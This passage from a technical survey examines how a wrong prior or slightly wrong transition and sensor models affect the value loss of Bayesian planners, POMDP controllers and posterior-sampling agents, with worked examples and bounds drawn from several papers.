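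The theorem is useful for an agent that will face many environments, or one environment drawn from a known kind, where the true prior is the frequency of each possible world. A manufacturer could estimate those frequencies from earlier machines. With K possible worlds and n earlier machines of known type, the expected total variation distance between the observed and true frequencies is at most ½√(K/n). An agent that plans over H steps with the observed frequencies as its prior therefore loses at most H√(K/n) on average. With ten worlds and ten steps, 1,000 earlier machines are enough to keep the average loss to at most 1.

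If the worlds form a continuum and the true distribution over them is continuous, the total variation distance between that distribution and the observed frequencies is 1 for any sample size. This is because the observed frequencies put all their weight on finitely many points, which have probability zero under a continuous distribution. Kara and Yüksel were particularly concerned with this case because engineers usually fit models to data.

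### Priors that converge while the loss remains

With probability 1, observed frequencies converge weakly to the true distribution, meaning that the average of any bounded continuous function converges to its true expected value. Kara and Yüksel showed by counterexample that weak convergence is not enough for the loss to vanish.

In one example, a controller estimates a hidden number x with u and incurs a loss of (x − u)². A sensor shows x half the time and otherwise shows 0. The number x is actually 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the controller believes it is 1/n or 1 with equal probability. As n grows, this belief converges weakly to the true distribution, and the Wasserstein distance between them is 1/(2n).

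The controller believes that x is never 0, so it takes a reading of 0 as proof that the sensor has failed. It concludes that the reading carries no information about x and estimates x as close to 1/2. In fact, three quarters of all readings are 0, and two thirds of those come from x = 0. The best estimate after a reading of 0 is therefore 1/3, and the lowest attainable cost is 1/6. The controller is off by about 1/2 each time it reads 0, so its cost tends to 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16. This limit exceeds the lowest attainable cost by 1/48, so increasing n does not remove the loss.

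Kara and Yüksel present this as an example about the optimal cost, which they say tends to 3/16 instead of 1/6 under the controller's prior. That figure is wrong. The controller expects the sensor to fail half the time, so the optimal cost under its own prior tends to 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and 3/16 is the cost of its policy under the true prior. Another theorem in the same paper also rules out 3/16, since it implies that the limit of the optimal cost can't exceed 1/6 for a sensor like this one. Their conclusion still holds because 1/8 also differs from 1/6, and with the corrected numbers the example has a lasting loss as well as a lasting error in the forecast.

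The same problem arises with a digital sensor that reports only whether x is below 1/2. Suppose x is 1/2 or 1 with equal probability, but the controller's prior replaces 1/2 with 1/2 − 1/n. Under this prior, the sensor would distinguish the two values, so the controller predicts zero error. But neither true value is below 1/2, so the sensor gives the same report for both. The controller always estimates 1, with a mean squared error of 1/8, while the best policy estimates 3/4, with a mean squared error of 1/16.

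Their separate example of a lasting loss uses a stronger kind of convergence. The true x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the sensor shows x half the time and an unrelated random number otherwise. The controller's prior divides the interval into 2n narrow strips and spreads all the probability over alternate strips, leaving the rest empty. As n grows, the probability of every fixed event converges to its true value, which weak convergence alone doesn't guarantee. But a reading in an empty strip convinces the controller that the sensor has failed, and it trusts readings in the other strips too much. Its cost tends to 2/27, while the best attainable cost is 1/16, so the loss tends to 5/432, or about 19% of the best cost. The TV stays at 1/2 for every n, because the event "x lies in an empty strip" changes with n and always has probability 1/2 under the truth and 0 under the controller's prior.

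### When similar worlds look similar

In each of these examples, a tiny change in the hidden state greatly changes the distribution of sensor readings. For the failing sensor, x = 0 always gives a reading of 0, while x = 1/n does so only half the time, so the TV distance between the two distributions is 1/2 for every n. A slightly wrong prior can then lead the controller to interpret the evidence very differently.

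Kara and Yüksel proved that the loss goes to zero as the assumed prior converges weakly to the true one, if the sensor is continuous in total variation (TV). This means that as two hidden states approach each other, the TV distance between the distributions of their readings goes to zero. A sensor that adds noise with a continuous density meets this condition. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, two states that are 0.01 apart give reading distributions with a TV distance of about 0.04. For problems with many steps, they also require a bounded, continuous cost, a closed and bounded set of actions, and transition probabilities that are at least weakly continuous in the state and action.

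An unknown MDP with finitely many states and actions meets these conditions because the agent sees the physical state exactly, and a small change in the transition kernel changes the probabilities of the next state only slightly. So if the agent's priors over kernels converge weakly to the true prior, its discounted value loss goes to zero. This means that a designer can build the prior from frequencies observed in earlier environments, and the loss will vanish as the number of environments grows, even when the possible kernels form a continuum. But the theorem gives no rate, so a designer can't use it to work out how many earlier environments are enough.

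### A bound for priors over transition kernels

Kara and Yüksel show that, for problems with a single decision, if the cost multiplied by the density of the reading has slope at most α in the hidden state, the optimal costs under two priors differ by at most α times the Wasserstein distance between the priors. This bounds the error in the predicted optimal cost, but not the loss from acting on the wrong prior.

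When the agent plans over H steps with an unknown transition kernel, we can derive a bound on the loss from the simulation lemma. Let the distance between two kernels be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between their next-state distributions, and let W₁ be the Wasserstein distance between priors under this metric. Assume the agent knows the rewards and the starting distribution. The lemma then implies that the values of any fixed policy under two kernels a distance d apart differ by at most H(H − 1)d/2, even if the policy depends on history.

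Now turn Q into P by moving probability between kernels as cheaply as possible. Moving a small amount of probability m over a distance d changes the policy's average value by at most m·H(H − 1)d/2. The amounts m·d add up to W₁, so for every policy

|V(π; P) − V(π; Q)| ≤ H(H − 1)/2 · W₁(P, Q).

Applying this to the two outer brackets of the loss gives

loss ≤ H(H − 1) · W₁(P, Q).

If each prior puts all its weight on one kernel, W₁ is the distance between those kernels, and the W₁ bound becomes the simulation lemma's bound on planning loss. The loss for the earlier machine with two settings comes close to that bound, so loss can grow with the square of the horizon here too.

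The counterexamples don't contradict this result, because the result uses a different distance between worlds. In the sensor example, 0 and 1/n count as close because the numbers are close. If we instead measure distance by the total variation between the distributions of readings, the two worlds are 1/2 apart for every n. Turning one prior into the other requires moving half of the probability that distance, so the priors stay 1/4 apart.

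The Wasserstein bound is most useful for particle approximations, which replace a continuous prior with a finite list of sample kernels. The TV distance between a continuous prior and any such list is 1, so the TV bound is 2H. Suppose the only unknown is the probability that an action leads to one next state instead of another, and the true prior over that probability is uniform. A list of N equally spaced values has a Wasserstein distance of 1/(4N) from this prior. Over ten steps, the Wasserstein bound is 90/(4N), or about 0.23 for 100 particles, while the TV bound is 20.

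This holds even though the true kernel is almost never on the list. The agent's prior therefore has no grain of truth, and after enough data its posterior may settle on a single wrong kernel. Over a fixed horizon, the average loss is still small because almost every possible true kernel is close to one on the list.

The number of particles grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. A grid of k values for each of d unknown probabilities at different states has kᵈ particles, and every kernel is within 1/(2k) of one of them. Keeping the ten-step bound below 1 requires k = 45, so three unknowns need 45³, or about 91,000 particles. Even a small problem with ten unknowns would need about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ particles to meet this guarantee, which is impractical, though a planner may do well with far fewer in practice.

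Neither bound is always better. The distance between two kernels never exceeds 1, so W₁ is at most TV, but the Wasserstein bound has a factor of H − 1 where the TV bound has 2. When H = 10, the Wasserstein bound is smaller only if W₁ is less than 2/9 of TV, which requires most of the misplaced probability to be on kernels close to the right ones.

In their 2024 review, Kara and Yüksel give conditions under which the optimal value of a POMDP changes in proportion to the Wasserstein distance between beliefs. One condition is that neighbouring hidden states have next-state distributions that are close in total variation (TV). This condition fails when the hidden state includes an unknown kernel that can vary continuously. The kernel is fixed over time, so even two almost identical kernels give next-state distributions with a TV distance of 1. The derivation from the simulation lemma avoids this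 problem because it compares only the agent's possible observations and rewards.

### When the belief corrects itself

All these bounds depend on the initial error in the prior and ignore later corrections to the belief. *Robustness to Incorrect Priors and Controlled Filter Stability* (McDonald and Yüksel, 2022) studied how much the bound improves if the belief corrects itself. It split the loss at a chosen step n into the loss during the first n steps, the loss from being in a worse position at step n, and the loss afterwards from continuing to plan from a wrong belief.

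In the ten-step example, suppose n = 1, the true probability is 0.12 and the agent believes it is 0.08. This agent gains 0.38 at the first step by playing safe, because the safe action yields 0.5 and a try yields only 0.12 on average. But an agent that has tried the new action can expect 5.04 from the other nine steps, and one that hasn't can expect at most 4.60. The missing information therefore loses the agent 0.44, the largest part of the damage. The agent then keeps playing safe and earns 4.50 instead of 4.60, which loses another 0.10. Its total loss is −0.38 + 0.44 + 0.10 = 0.16.

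After n steps, the agent's current belief serves as the prior for the remaining steps, so Kara and Yüksel's bound applies to the loss from then on, with the error in the current belief replacing the error in the original prior. If a wrongly initialised belief converges to the correct one under every policy, the loss after step n goes to zero as n grows.

The simplest result is for long-run average cost, which losses in the first n steps do not affect. Suppose beliefs converge in this way, and the agent's prior gives positive probability to everything the true prior does. The loss is then at most the largest difference in optimal long-run cost between any two starting beliefs. If that difference is zero, a wrong prior causes no long-run loss, however wrong it is. The difference may be zero for a controller that tracks a randomly drifting machine, because the machine's starting state hardly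 matters after a while.

With discounting, early losses count, so McDonald and Yüksel assume that the belief error shrinks by a fixed factor α at every step. Their bound doesn't depend on the priors, but it is weak. With γ = 0.9, costs between 0 and 1 and equally good starting beliefs, the largest possible loss is 10. The bound is 4.8 if the belief error halves at every step and 9.4 if it shrinks by 10% per step. When the error halves, Kara and Yüksel's original bound is smaller if the total variation between the priors is below about 0.12.

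### Why an unknown MDP stays unknown

An error in the belief can fade either because the dynamics make the starting state irrelevant or because the observations reveal the current state. The earlier theorems on mixing showed that the first cannot happen when the MDP is unknown, because the MDP's identity never changes. Kara and Yüksel's review gives an alternative condition, which requires the distributions of the next hidden state to stay within a constant factor of one common measure, whatever the current state. This condition also fails when there are two possible MDPs, because neither can turn into the other.

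The discounted theorem also requires the error to shrink under every policy. In the example, an agent that plays safe keeps a belief of 0.08 when the correct belief is 0.12, so the error stays at 0.04 and no α below 1 satisfies the requirement.

For the second possibility, McDonald and Yüksel use a condition they call one-step observability. It holds if, for every bounded continuous function of the hidden state, some bounded function of a single reading has nearly the same value on average, whatever the hidden state is. With finitely many states and readings, this means that the vectors of reading probabilities, one for each state, must be linearly independent. A sensor that identifies one of two states correctly with probability 0.9 meets the condition because (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are independent. The function that assigns 9/8 to a reading of "1" and −1/8 to a reading of "2" recovers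 the indicator of state 1, since its average is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2.

The proof applies Blackwell and Dubins' merging theorem to the readings. Under any fixed policy, forecasts of the next reading from the right and wrong priors converge. By observability, a forecast of the next reading determines the belief about the hidden state that produces it, so those beliefs converge too. The argument holds for every policy because the sensor's reading depends only on the current hidden state, not on the agent's actions.

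An unknown MDP fails this condition too. The agent's reading is the physical state, which looks the same whichever MDP produced it. Evidence about the MDP comes from transitions, so the agent needs at least two readings and the action between them. McDonald and Yüksel considered a version of observability with several readings, which works for systems without control. They explained that their proof doesn't extend to this version in controlled systems because the later readings depend on the agent's actions, which depend on everything it has seen before. They could cover this case only by restricting the policies, for example to ones that fix several actions in advance.

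An extra signal can reveal which world the agent is in. Suppose the machine in the ten-step example also has a display that names its type and is right 90% of the time, whatever the agent does. One reading of "G" multiplies the odds of G by 9, raising a belief of 0.08 to 0.44. After a few more readings, the agent nearly always knows which world it is in, even if it only plays safe. Over an unlimited run, its wrong prior causes no average loss per step. But the average-cost theorem still gives a bound of 0.5 per step, because the best long-run reward is 1 per step in world G and 0.5 in world B. The theorem is strong only if every starting belief leads to the same long-run result, but when an agent doesn't know which MDP it faces, that result usually depends on the MDP.

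## 2020 to 2025: wrong probabilities inside the belief update

The bounds for a wrong prior assume that the agent describes each possible world correctly and is wrong only about how likely each one is. If its transition probabilities are wrong too, that error also affects every belief update.

### A bound for both errors

Let the true prior P and the agent's prior Q differ by at most ε in total variation (TV). For each world θ, suppose the agent's transition kernel T̂_θ is within δ in TV of the true kernel T_θ at every state and action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent knows each world's reward function.

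Take any fixed policy π and turn the truth into the agent's model in two steps. Replacing P with Q changes the value of π by at most Hε, as in the bound for a wrong prior. Replacing every T_θ with T̂_θ changes its value in each world by at most H(H − 1)δ/2, by the simulation lemma. Therefore

|V(π; P, T) − V(π; Q, T̂)| ≤ Hε + H(H − 1)δ/2.

Applying this to the two outer brackets of the value loss, as before, gives

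loss ≤ 2Hε + H(H − 1)δ.

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound for ten steps is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, out of a possible 10. For 100 steps it is 10 + 99 = 109, which exceeds the maximum total reward of 100, so the bound is uninformative. Beyond 11 steps, the kernel error adds more to the bound than the prior error, even though it is one fifth as large.

The overlap argument that Lobel and Parr used for a single model gives a slightly tighter bound. The truth and the agent's model share at least 1 − ε of their probability over worlds, and each transition preserves at least a fraction 1 − δ of that shared probability. Expected rewards after t transitions therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − δ)^t. Summing over the steps and doubling gives a loss bound of 1.83 for ten steps and 79.5 for 100. The 100-step bound is no longer vacuous, but it still allows the agent to lose most of its reward.

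### Why the posterior needs no separate term

Neither bound has a term for the error in the posterior, because a wrong posterior can reduce reward only through the actions it leads to, and the inequality above holds for every policy. The same reasoning applies to the earlier bound for POMDPs with wrong parameters.

This requires the agent to plan and update its belief with the same T̂. If it planned with one set of probabilities and updated with another, its policy would no longer be optimal for its own model, and the shortfall would have to be added to the bound, as for any imperfect planner.

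Over a short run, the posterior probability of the true world is also unlikely to fall far. If the agent's version of that world were exact, the chance of this probability ever falling from p to q would be at most q/p, as in the analysis of posterior sampling. Real histories of t steps differ from that version's histories by at most tδ in TV, so the chance of such a fall within t steps is at most q/p + tδ. For δ = 0.01, a fall from 0.5 to 0.05 within ten steps has a probability of at most 0.2. By 100 steps, this bound exceeds 1, so it too guarantees nothing.

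### How a small error misleads the belief

Suppose a pump is either sound or worn. At each step, a sound pump trips with probability 0.01 and a worn one with probability 0.02. The agent is right about worn pumps but thinks a sound pump trips with probability 0.001, so δ is only 0.009. The pump is in fact sound, and the agent starts out 99% sure of this.

Each trip multiplies the agent's odds in favor of "worn" by 0.02/0.001 = 20. Each step without a trip multiplies them by 0.98/0.999, or about 0.981. A typical run of 100 steps contains one trip, so it multiplies the odds by 20 × 0.981⁹⁹, or about 3. With the correct probabilities, the same run would lower the odds by about a quarter.

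The true distribution has a KL divergence of 0.0141 from the agent's model of a sound pump and 0.0031 from its model of a worn one. The log-odds in favor of "worn" therefore rise by about 0.011 per step on average, and the agent reaches even odds after about 420 steps. After 1,000 steps it is typically more than 99% sure that a sound pump is worn, and further evidence strengthens the mistake.

Suppose running at full load earns 1 per step if the pump is sound and 0 if it is worn, while half load earns 0.5 either way. The trip rate doesn't depend on the load, and the agent learns its earnings only at the end. Once the agent considers "worn" more likely, it switches to half load, and if the pump is actually sound, it loses 0.5 per step from then on. This is consistent with the bound, which for δ = 0.009 becomes vacuous at about 112 steps, well before the typical switch.

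Rare events make the problem worse. For probabilities near 1/2, KL divergence is roughly proportional to the squared difference, so errors of size δ can reverse the ranking of two worlds only if their probabilities differ by less than about 2δ. The pump trips too rarely for this limit to hold. If worn pumps tripped with probability 0.03 and the agent knew it, the two worlds' trip probabilities would differ by 0.02, which is more than 2δ, but the agent would still end up believing that the pump is worn.

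### Models that converge to the truth

Kara and Yüksel proved a discounted version of the kernel bound in their work on incorrect system models, which appeared in its journal version in 2020. If costs are at most c in size and the model's kernel is within δ of the truth in TV, a controller that plans from the model pays at most

4γδc/(1 − γ)²

more than necessary. The central step shows that the probability distributions over whole histories differ, after k steps, by at most k times the one-step error. As with their bound for wrong priors, the constant can be halved if costs lie between 0 and c. For γ = 0.9, δ = 0.01 and c = 1, that gives 1.8 out of 10. The theorem allows any sensor and any hidden state, so the hidden state can include the identity of the MDP.

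The theorem does not help when the worst-case TV error stays large, which happens if the predicted position of a deterministic system is always slightly off. Kara and Yüksel therefore asked when the loss goes to zero along a sequence of models that approach the truth in a weaker sense. In the table below, setwise convergence means that the probability of each fixed event converges.

| How the models converge | Hidden state | Visible state |
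|---|---|---|
| In TV, uniformly over states and actions | loss vanishes | loss vanishes |
| In TV, for each state and action separately | loss vanishes under extra continuity in the actions | same |
| Setwise | loss can persist | loss vanishes if the policy is optimal from every starting state |
| Weakly | loss vanishes if the sensor is continuous in TV | loss vanishes if the policy is optimal from every starting state |

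Every row below the first also needs a bounded, continuous cost, a closed and bounded set of actions, and some continuity in the kernels. Convergence must also hold under small changes in the action and, for weak convergence, in the state. With finitely many states and actions, these distinctions disappear, and it is enough that every transition probability converges. An agent with finitely many candidate MDPs meets this condition if it keeps getting more data on each of them.

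The condition about starting states comes from a counterexample in which the controller sees the state exactly. The true system always moves to state 1. The model has it land at 1 − 1/n or 1 + 1/n instead, unless the controller takes a special action that costs 3. Starting from 0, the controller expects to stay just below 1 at no cost. Its plan for state 1 itself is irrelevant according to the model, so a policy that takes the costly action there still counts as optimal. In reality the system is at 1 from the second step on, and the controller pays 3 every time. With γ = 0.9 its total cost is 27, while the best policy pays nothing. (The paper gives 3/(1 − γ) = 30, which also charges for the first step.)

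A controller can avoid this by solving the Bellman equation at every state, including those it would never reach under its model, or by using only policies whose actions vary gradually with the state. The setwise counterexample is similar. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into narrow strips, and the model predicts that the state will stay in alternate strips. The state can actually land anywhere in the interval, and the average cost per step tends to 1.25, although 0.5 was attainable.

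A noisy sensor can help, because the policy in the first counterexample depends on telling state 1 from its closest neighbours, which a controller with a noisy sensor cannot do. If the sensor is continuous in total variation, weak convergence makes the forecast accurate for all policies at once.

Kara and Yüksel give an example of TV convergence at each state and action separately in which the model predicts an average cost of 1.1 per step but the actual average is about 1.42. They list it as a failure of robustness, but the planned action is also optimal in the true system, so the wrong forecast causes no loss. A small change to the example does produce a loss. Suppose action 0 earns 0.5, every other action between 0 and 1 earns nothing, and the nth model wrongly predicts that action 1/n earns 1. For any fixed action, the model is exactly right once n is large enough. But an agent planning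 with the nth model always picks action 1/n, the only action that model gets wrong, and earns 0.5 less per step than it would with action 0.

These results also cover a controller that knows how the next state depends on the current state, the action and a noise term, but must learn the noise distribution from data. If it can recover the noise values from observed transitions, their empirical distribution converges weakly to the true one, and the conditions in the last row of the table apply. If the noise has a continuous density, suitable estimators converge in TV, and the loss goes to zero with any sensor. None of these limit results gives a rate of convergence.

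### Bounds that follow the belief

Demirci, Kara and Yüksel (2025), in *Sensitivity of Filter Kernels and Robustness Bounds to Transition and Measurement Kernel*, give explicit bounds for errors in both the transition and the observation probabilities. They analyze how far a wrong model can shift the next belief, and then how much that shift affects performance, instead of comparing whole histories.

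Let δ_T and δ_O be the worst-case total variation errors of the transition and observation kernels, and let D be the greatest distance between two states. The distribution of the next belief shifts by at most (D + 4)(δ_T + δ_O) in Wasserstein distance. Part of the shift comes from mispredicting the next observation, and the rest from computing the wrong posterior after seeing it.

The shift matters little if the optimal cost changes slowly with the belief. Let K₁ be the steepest slope of the one-step cost in the state, and α the rate at which the next-state distribution changes, in TV, as the current state changes. Let δ(Q) be the overlap between the observation distributions of the two most distinguishable states, so that 0 means they never give the same reading. Define K₂ = αD(3 − 2δ(Q)). If K₂ is below 1, the slope of the optimal cost is at most K₁/(1 − γK₂), and

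loss ≤ 2γK₁ / [(1 − γ)²(1 − γK₂)] · (D + 4)(δ_T + δ_O).

In one of the paper's examples, the state lies between 0 and 1 and moves with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, truncated to that interval. There α is at most 0.4/σ, so K₂ is guaranteed to be below 1 for every sensor only if σ exceeds about 1.2, which is more than the width of the interval. With σ = 2, γ = 0.9, K₁ = 1, a transition error of 0.01, a perfect sensor model and costs between 0 and 1, the bound is 19.5, although the total cost cannot exceed 10.

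A second version requires the optimal cost under the wrong model to have a bounded slope too, and it removes one factor of 1/(1 − γ). If both models have the same K₂, it gives 1.95, close to the 1.8 from comparing histories. (A corollary in the paper multiplies the two slopes, but the theorem behind it adds them, as this figure does.)

The method does better on long-run average cost. Under similar conditions, and a further one that ties the policy's average cost to its discounted costs, the loss per step is at most

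[K₁/(1 − K₂) + K₁/(1 − K₂′)] · (D + 4)(δ_T + δ_O),

where K₂′ belongs to the wrong model. In the example this is 0.25 per step however long the system runs. Comparing histories gives no useful bound over an unlimited run, because the difference between them keeps growing.

The transition error can also be measured in Wasserstein distance if the sensor's readings change gradually with the state. Suppose the model's predicted position is always within 0.01 of the truth, and the sensor adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Then δ_T can be replaced by a value of at most 0.005, even if the TV error is much larger. Demirci and colleagues use this to justify rounding continuous states and readings to a finite grid. The bound shrinks in proportion to the cell widths.

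None of the loss bounds covers an agent that doesn't know which MDP it faces. Because the MDP's identity is fixed, αD is at least 1, and K₂ is at least 3 − 2δ(Q), which is never below 1. An alternative condition from Demirci and colleagues requires the distance between two hidden states to shrink on average at each step, and it fails for the same reason.

The same difficulty affects one of their examples, in which a moving sensor measures the direction of a target at a fixed, unknown position. They apply the discounted bound, but the smoothness condition fails because the target never moves, so the next-state distributions for two nearby positions have a TV distance of 1. The bound on the shift in the next belief doesn't need this condition and still holds. Demirci and colleagues acknowledge that comparing whole histories requires weaker assumptions, and that method still works when the hidden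 identity is fixed.

### Planning with a simplified sensor model

Sometimes an agent uses a wrong model on purpose. A robot may have an accurate neural network that gives the probability of each camera image at each location, but the network is too slow to run thousands of times during planning. In *Simplifying Complex Observation Models in Continuous POMDP Planning with Probabilistic Guarantees*, Lev-Yehudi, Barenboim and Indelman (2023) have the robot plan with a faster observation model and use the accurate one to update its belief on real images.

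Let Δ(x) be twice the TV distance between the two models' observations at state x. For any fixed policy, the values under the two models differ by at most

Σ_i V_i^max · E[Δ(x_i)],

where V_i^max is the most reward that can remain at step i, and the expectation is over the states the policy visits under the cheap model. The proof replaces the accurate model with the cheap one at one observation after another and adds up the changes.

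This bound depends on which regions the agent visits. Suppose an agent makes ten decisions with rewards between 0 and 1, and the models differ by 0.05 in TV, but only in one region. If the agent is in that region only for its third and fourth observations after the start, the bound is 0.1 × (7 + 6) = 1.3. If the models differed by that much everywhere, the bound would be 4.5.

Before the robot is deployed, a computer samples many states and estimates Δ at each one. During planning, the robot weights those stored values by the probability of moving to each sampled state. It adds up the result along each plan like a second reward, without running the accurate model.

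The robot also has to approximate its belief with particles (sampled states) and its values by search, so the final guarantee is probabilistic. With high probability, the planner's estimate is within Φ̂, the estimated sum above, plus four error terms of the policy's value under the accurate model. Two of the terms cover the particle and search errors in the value, and the other two cover the same errors in Φ̂. Lev-Yehudi and colleagues show that enough particles make the particle errors as small as desired, but for ten undiscounted rewards between 0 and 1, their formula requires at least 240 million particles to keep the particle error in the value below 1 with 95% probability.

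They tested the method in a simulated arena where an agent must reach a goal without hitting a wall. The agent's position readings are precise near a row of beacons and poor elsewhere. Near the beacons, the accurate model is a mixture of 1,126 Gaussians and the simpler model is a single Gaussian. At the sampled states the planner kept, the total variation distance between the two is roughly 0.035 to 0.06. Over 100 runs with each model, planning was much faster with the simpler one, even including the time to compute the bound.

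They also compared the action with the highest estimated value to the action with the highest guaranteed value, which is the estimate minus Φ̂. The two often differed during the first seven steps. The guaranteed-value rule tended to steer the agent away from the beacons because the models disagree there, even though the agent can best determine its position near them. They report planning times and choices of action, but not how much reward the agent lost by using the faster model.

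The bound applies to one policy at a time, so by itself it does not limit the value loss. A planner could bound the loss by solving a second problem with the local error terms added to the reward. The optimal value of that problem is an upper limit on the value of any policy under the accurate model, so subtracting the chosen policy's guaranteed value from it bounds that policy's loss.

### What one must know to compute each bound

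| Method | Error required | Other inputs | Covers a fixed, unknown MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing whole histories | ε, and the largest δ over all worlds, states and actions | horizon or discount factor, range of rewards | yes |
| Following the belief | largest transition and observation errors | discount factor, size of the state space, slopes of the cost and the true kernel, sensor overlap | no |
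| Weighting the sensor error by location | sensor error at sampled states | correct transition model, largest rewards | only for sensor errors |

In the first two methods, the errors are distances from a truth the agent doesn't know, so a limit on them has to come from data or an engineering tolerance. If an action has two possible results and an engineer has observed it n times in a given state, the average error in the estimated probability is at most 1/(2√n). Reducing this error to 0.01 takes up to 2,500 observations, and the bound requires this accuracy for every action in every state of every candidate world.

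Lev-Yehudi and colleagues avoid this problem because they have both models and can measure the difference directly. However, their bound is relative to the accurate model, so it does not include the neural network's errors in predicting what the camera will show.

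## 2021 to 2026: posterior sampling with a wrong prior

The bounds on value loss apply to an agent that plans exactly or nearly exactly for its own belief. Posterior sampling avoids most of the computation this planning requires by acting on a single draw from the posterior. Liu and Li had shown how its regret depends on the prior when there are two actions and two possible worlds. In 2021 Simchowitz and colleagues bounded the effect of a wrong prior for any number of actions and any pair of priors, and extended the bound to POMDPs.

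Their result compares posterior sampling with itself under two priors, which can come out very differently from the value loss. In the ten-step problem with the safe and the untried action, suppose the true probability of world G is 0.12. The expected totals are then:

| Agent's belief in G | Posterior sampling earns | Bayes-optimal planner earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 4.961 | 5.00 |
| 0.12 | 4.965 | 5.16 |
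| 0.50 | 5.100 | 5.16 |

A belief of 0.08 lowers posterior sampling's total by only 0.004. It makes posterior sampling try the new action later, which reduces the total in G but increases it in B. A belief of 0.5 is much further from the truth, yet it raises the total by 0.135, because posterior sampling explores too slowly in this problem and an optimistic prior makes it explore faster. The planner with the wrong belief of 0.08 still earns more than posterior sampling with the correct belief.

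### Algorithms that change gradually with the posterior

No general bound can cover every Bayesian algorithm. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that always takes a certain action if its prior gives any probability to that action being best. Moving a millionth of the prior's probability from one world to another can change every action this algorithm takes.

They therefore restrict the bound to algorithms whose actions change gradually with the posterior. Write alg(P) for an algorithm run with prior P. It is n-Monte Carlo if, for any two priors P and Q and any history,

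TV(next action of alg(P), next action of alg(Q)) ≤ n · TV(posterior from P, posterior from Q).

Posterior sampling is 1-Monte Carlo. The two agents' draws can be paired so that they differ with probability equal to the TV between the posteriors, and when the draws agree, so do the actions. If each agent draws k worlds, at least one pair differs with probability at most k times the TV. Any rule that chooses an action from k independent draws is therefore k-Monte Carlo. One such rule, k-shot Thompson sampling, takes the action with the highest reward in any of the k worlds, which makes it more optimistic than ordinary posterior sampling.

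The definition also covers some algorithms that look ahead. The knowledge gradient algorithm simulates the result of each action and picks the action expected to allow the best next decision. A version with k₁ simulated results per action and k₂ further draws after each result has n = |A| · k₁ · (2k₂ + 3), where |A| is the number of actions. With 20 actions and k₁ = k₂ = 10, n is 4,600.

### The bound and its proof

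Let P be the true prior, Q the agent's prior and ε the TV between them. Let B be the largest possible difference, within one world, between the average rewards of the best and the worst action. Then over H steps

|V(alg(P); P) − V(alg(Q); P)| ≤ 2nH²εB.

The proof first compares histories. Let both algorithms act in worlds that come from P. Begin with alg(P) in control of all H steps, and let alg(Q) take over one step earlier each time until it controls them all. Each change replaces the distribution of a single action and leaves the world's response to any given action as it was. The two joint distributions over worlds and histories therefore differ in TV by at most

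Σ_h E[ TV(action h of alg(P), action h of alg(Q)) ],

with the average taken over histories that alg(P) produces. By the n-Monte Carlo property, each term is at most n times the expected TV between the two posteriors.

The next step is what Simchowitz and colleagues call the de-conditioning lemma, which says that this expected TV is at most 2ε, however long the history. Each prior gives a joint distribution over worlds and histories. Construct a hybrid of the two, in which histories occur as often as they do under P but the world then follows Q's posterior. The hybrid and P's joint distribution have the same histories, so the TV between them is exactly the expected TV between the posteriors. By the triangle inequality, that is at most the sum of two distances:

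- P's joint distribution and Q's are ε apart, because a given world produces histories in the same way under both.
- Q's joint distribution and the hybrid have the same posteriors and differ only in how often each history occurs, which adds at most another ε.

The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose worlds Y and Z always give the same signal and world X gives another. The true prior puts 0.99 on Z and 0.01 on X, while the agent's prior puts 0.99 on Z and 0.01 on Y, so ε = 0.01. After the common signal, the agent wrongly keeps 0.01 on Y. After the rare signal, which has probability 0 under the agent's prior, its posterior is entirely wrong. The expected TV between the posteriors is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0199, just under 2ε.

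Summing over the steps shows that the distributions of the two histories differ by at most 2nHε in total variation. We can therefore couple the two runs so that they differ with probability at most 2nHε. The rewards are equal when the runs coincide and differ by at most HB otherwise, so the expected rewards differ by at most 2nH²εB.

A more careful count halves the bound. A different action at step h can affect only the H − h + 1 rewards from that step on, and at the first step the posteriors are still the priors, with a TV of ε instead of 2ε. Adding up the steps gives

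nεB · [H + 2(H − 1) + 2(H − 2) + … + 2] = nH²εB.

In the problem with the safe and the untried action, the two actions' average rewards differ by 0.5 in either world, so B = 0.5. For beliefs of 0.08 and 0.12 over ten steps, the published bound is 4 and the halved bound is 2. The actual difference is 0.004.

The argument needs no assumptions about the reward noise because the randomness it uses comes from the agent's own draws. Simchowitz and colleagues contrast this with a 2019 analysis of dynamic pricing, which also pairs the runs of a well-informed and a misinformed agent. That analysis covers more algorithms, but it requires sufficiently noisy rewards and an initial exploration phase in which the agent ignores its observations.

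If average rewards have no upper limit, as under a Gaussian prior, B can be infinite. When each action's average reward has Gaussian-like tails with scale σ under the true prior, Simchowitz and colleagues replace B with the spread of the actions' prior means plus

σ · (8 + 5√ln(|A|² / min{1, 2nHε})).

With six actions, σ = 1, prior means at most 0.5 apart and ε = 0.01, the bound over ten steps is about 40, well above the total reward available.

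### From bandits to MDPs

The proof doesn't require the problem to be a bandit. In an appendix, Simchowitz and colleagues extend it to Bayesian POMDPs, where the agent has a prior over environments with hidden states. An unknown MDP with visible states is a special case. If average rewards always lie in an interval of length B, the bound is again 2nH²εB.

Part (a) of Theorem E.1 in the appendix bounds the difference between the histories by 2Hε, but its proof gives 2nHε. The appendix's definition of the n-Monte Carlo property also omits the factor of n. The missing factor doesn't affect posterior sampling, where n is 1, and the reward bound in part (b) includes it.

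Unbounded rewards are a greater problem in an MDP than in a bandit, because a misinformed agent can steer the system into states that a well-informed agent would never visit. Simchowitz and colleagues mention linear control, where the state can grow without bound. The general version of their bound therefore depends on the rewards that both agents would collect.

An agent in an MDP often draws a new world from its posterior only at the start of each episode, then follows that world's best policy until the next draw. The same argument works if we count draws instead of steps. With m draws over H steps, episodes of equal length, and rewards between 0 and 1, the loss from the wrong prior is at most mHε. This bound is Hε for a single draw and H²ε for a draw at every step, where the extra factor of H is the number of draws.

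### A problem where the loss grows with the square of the horizon

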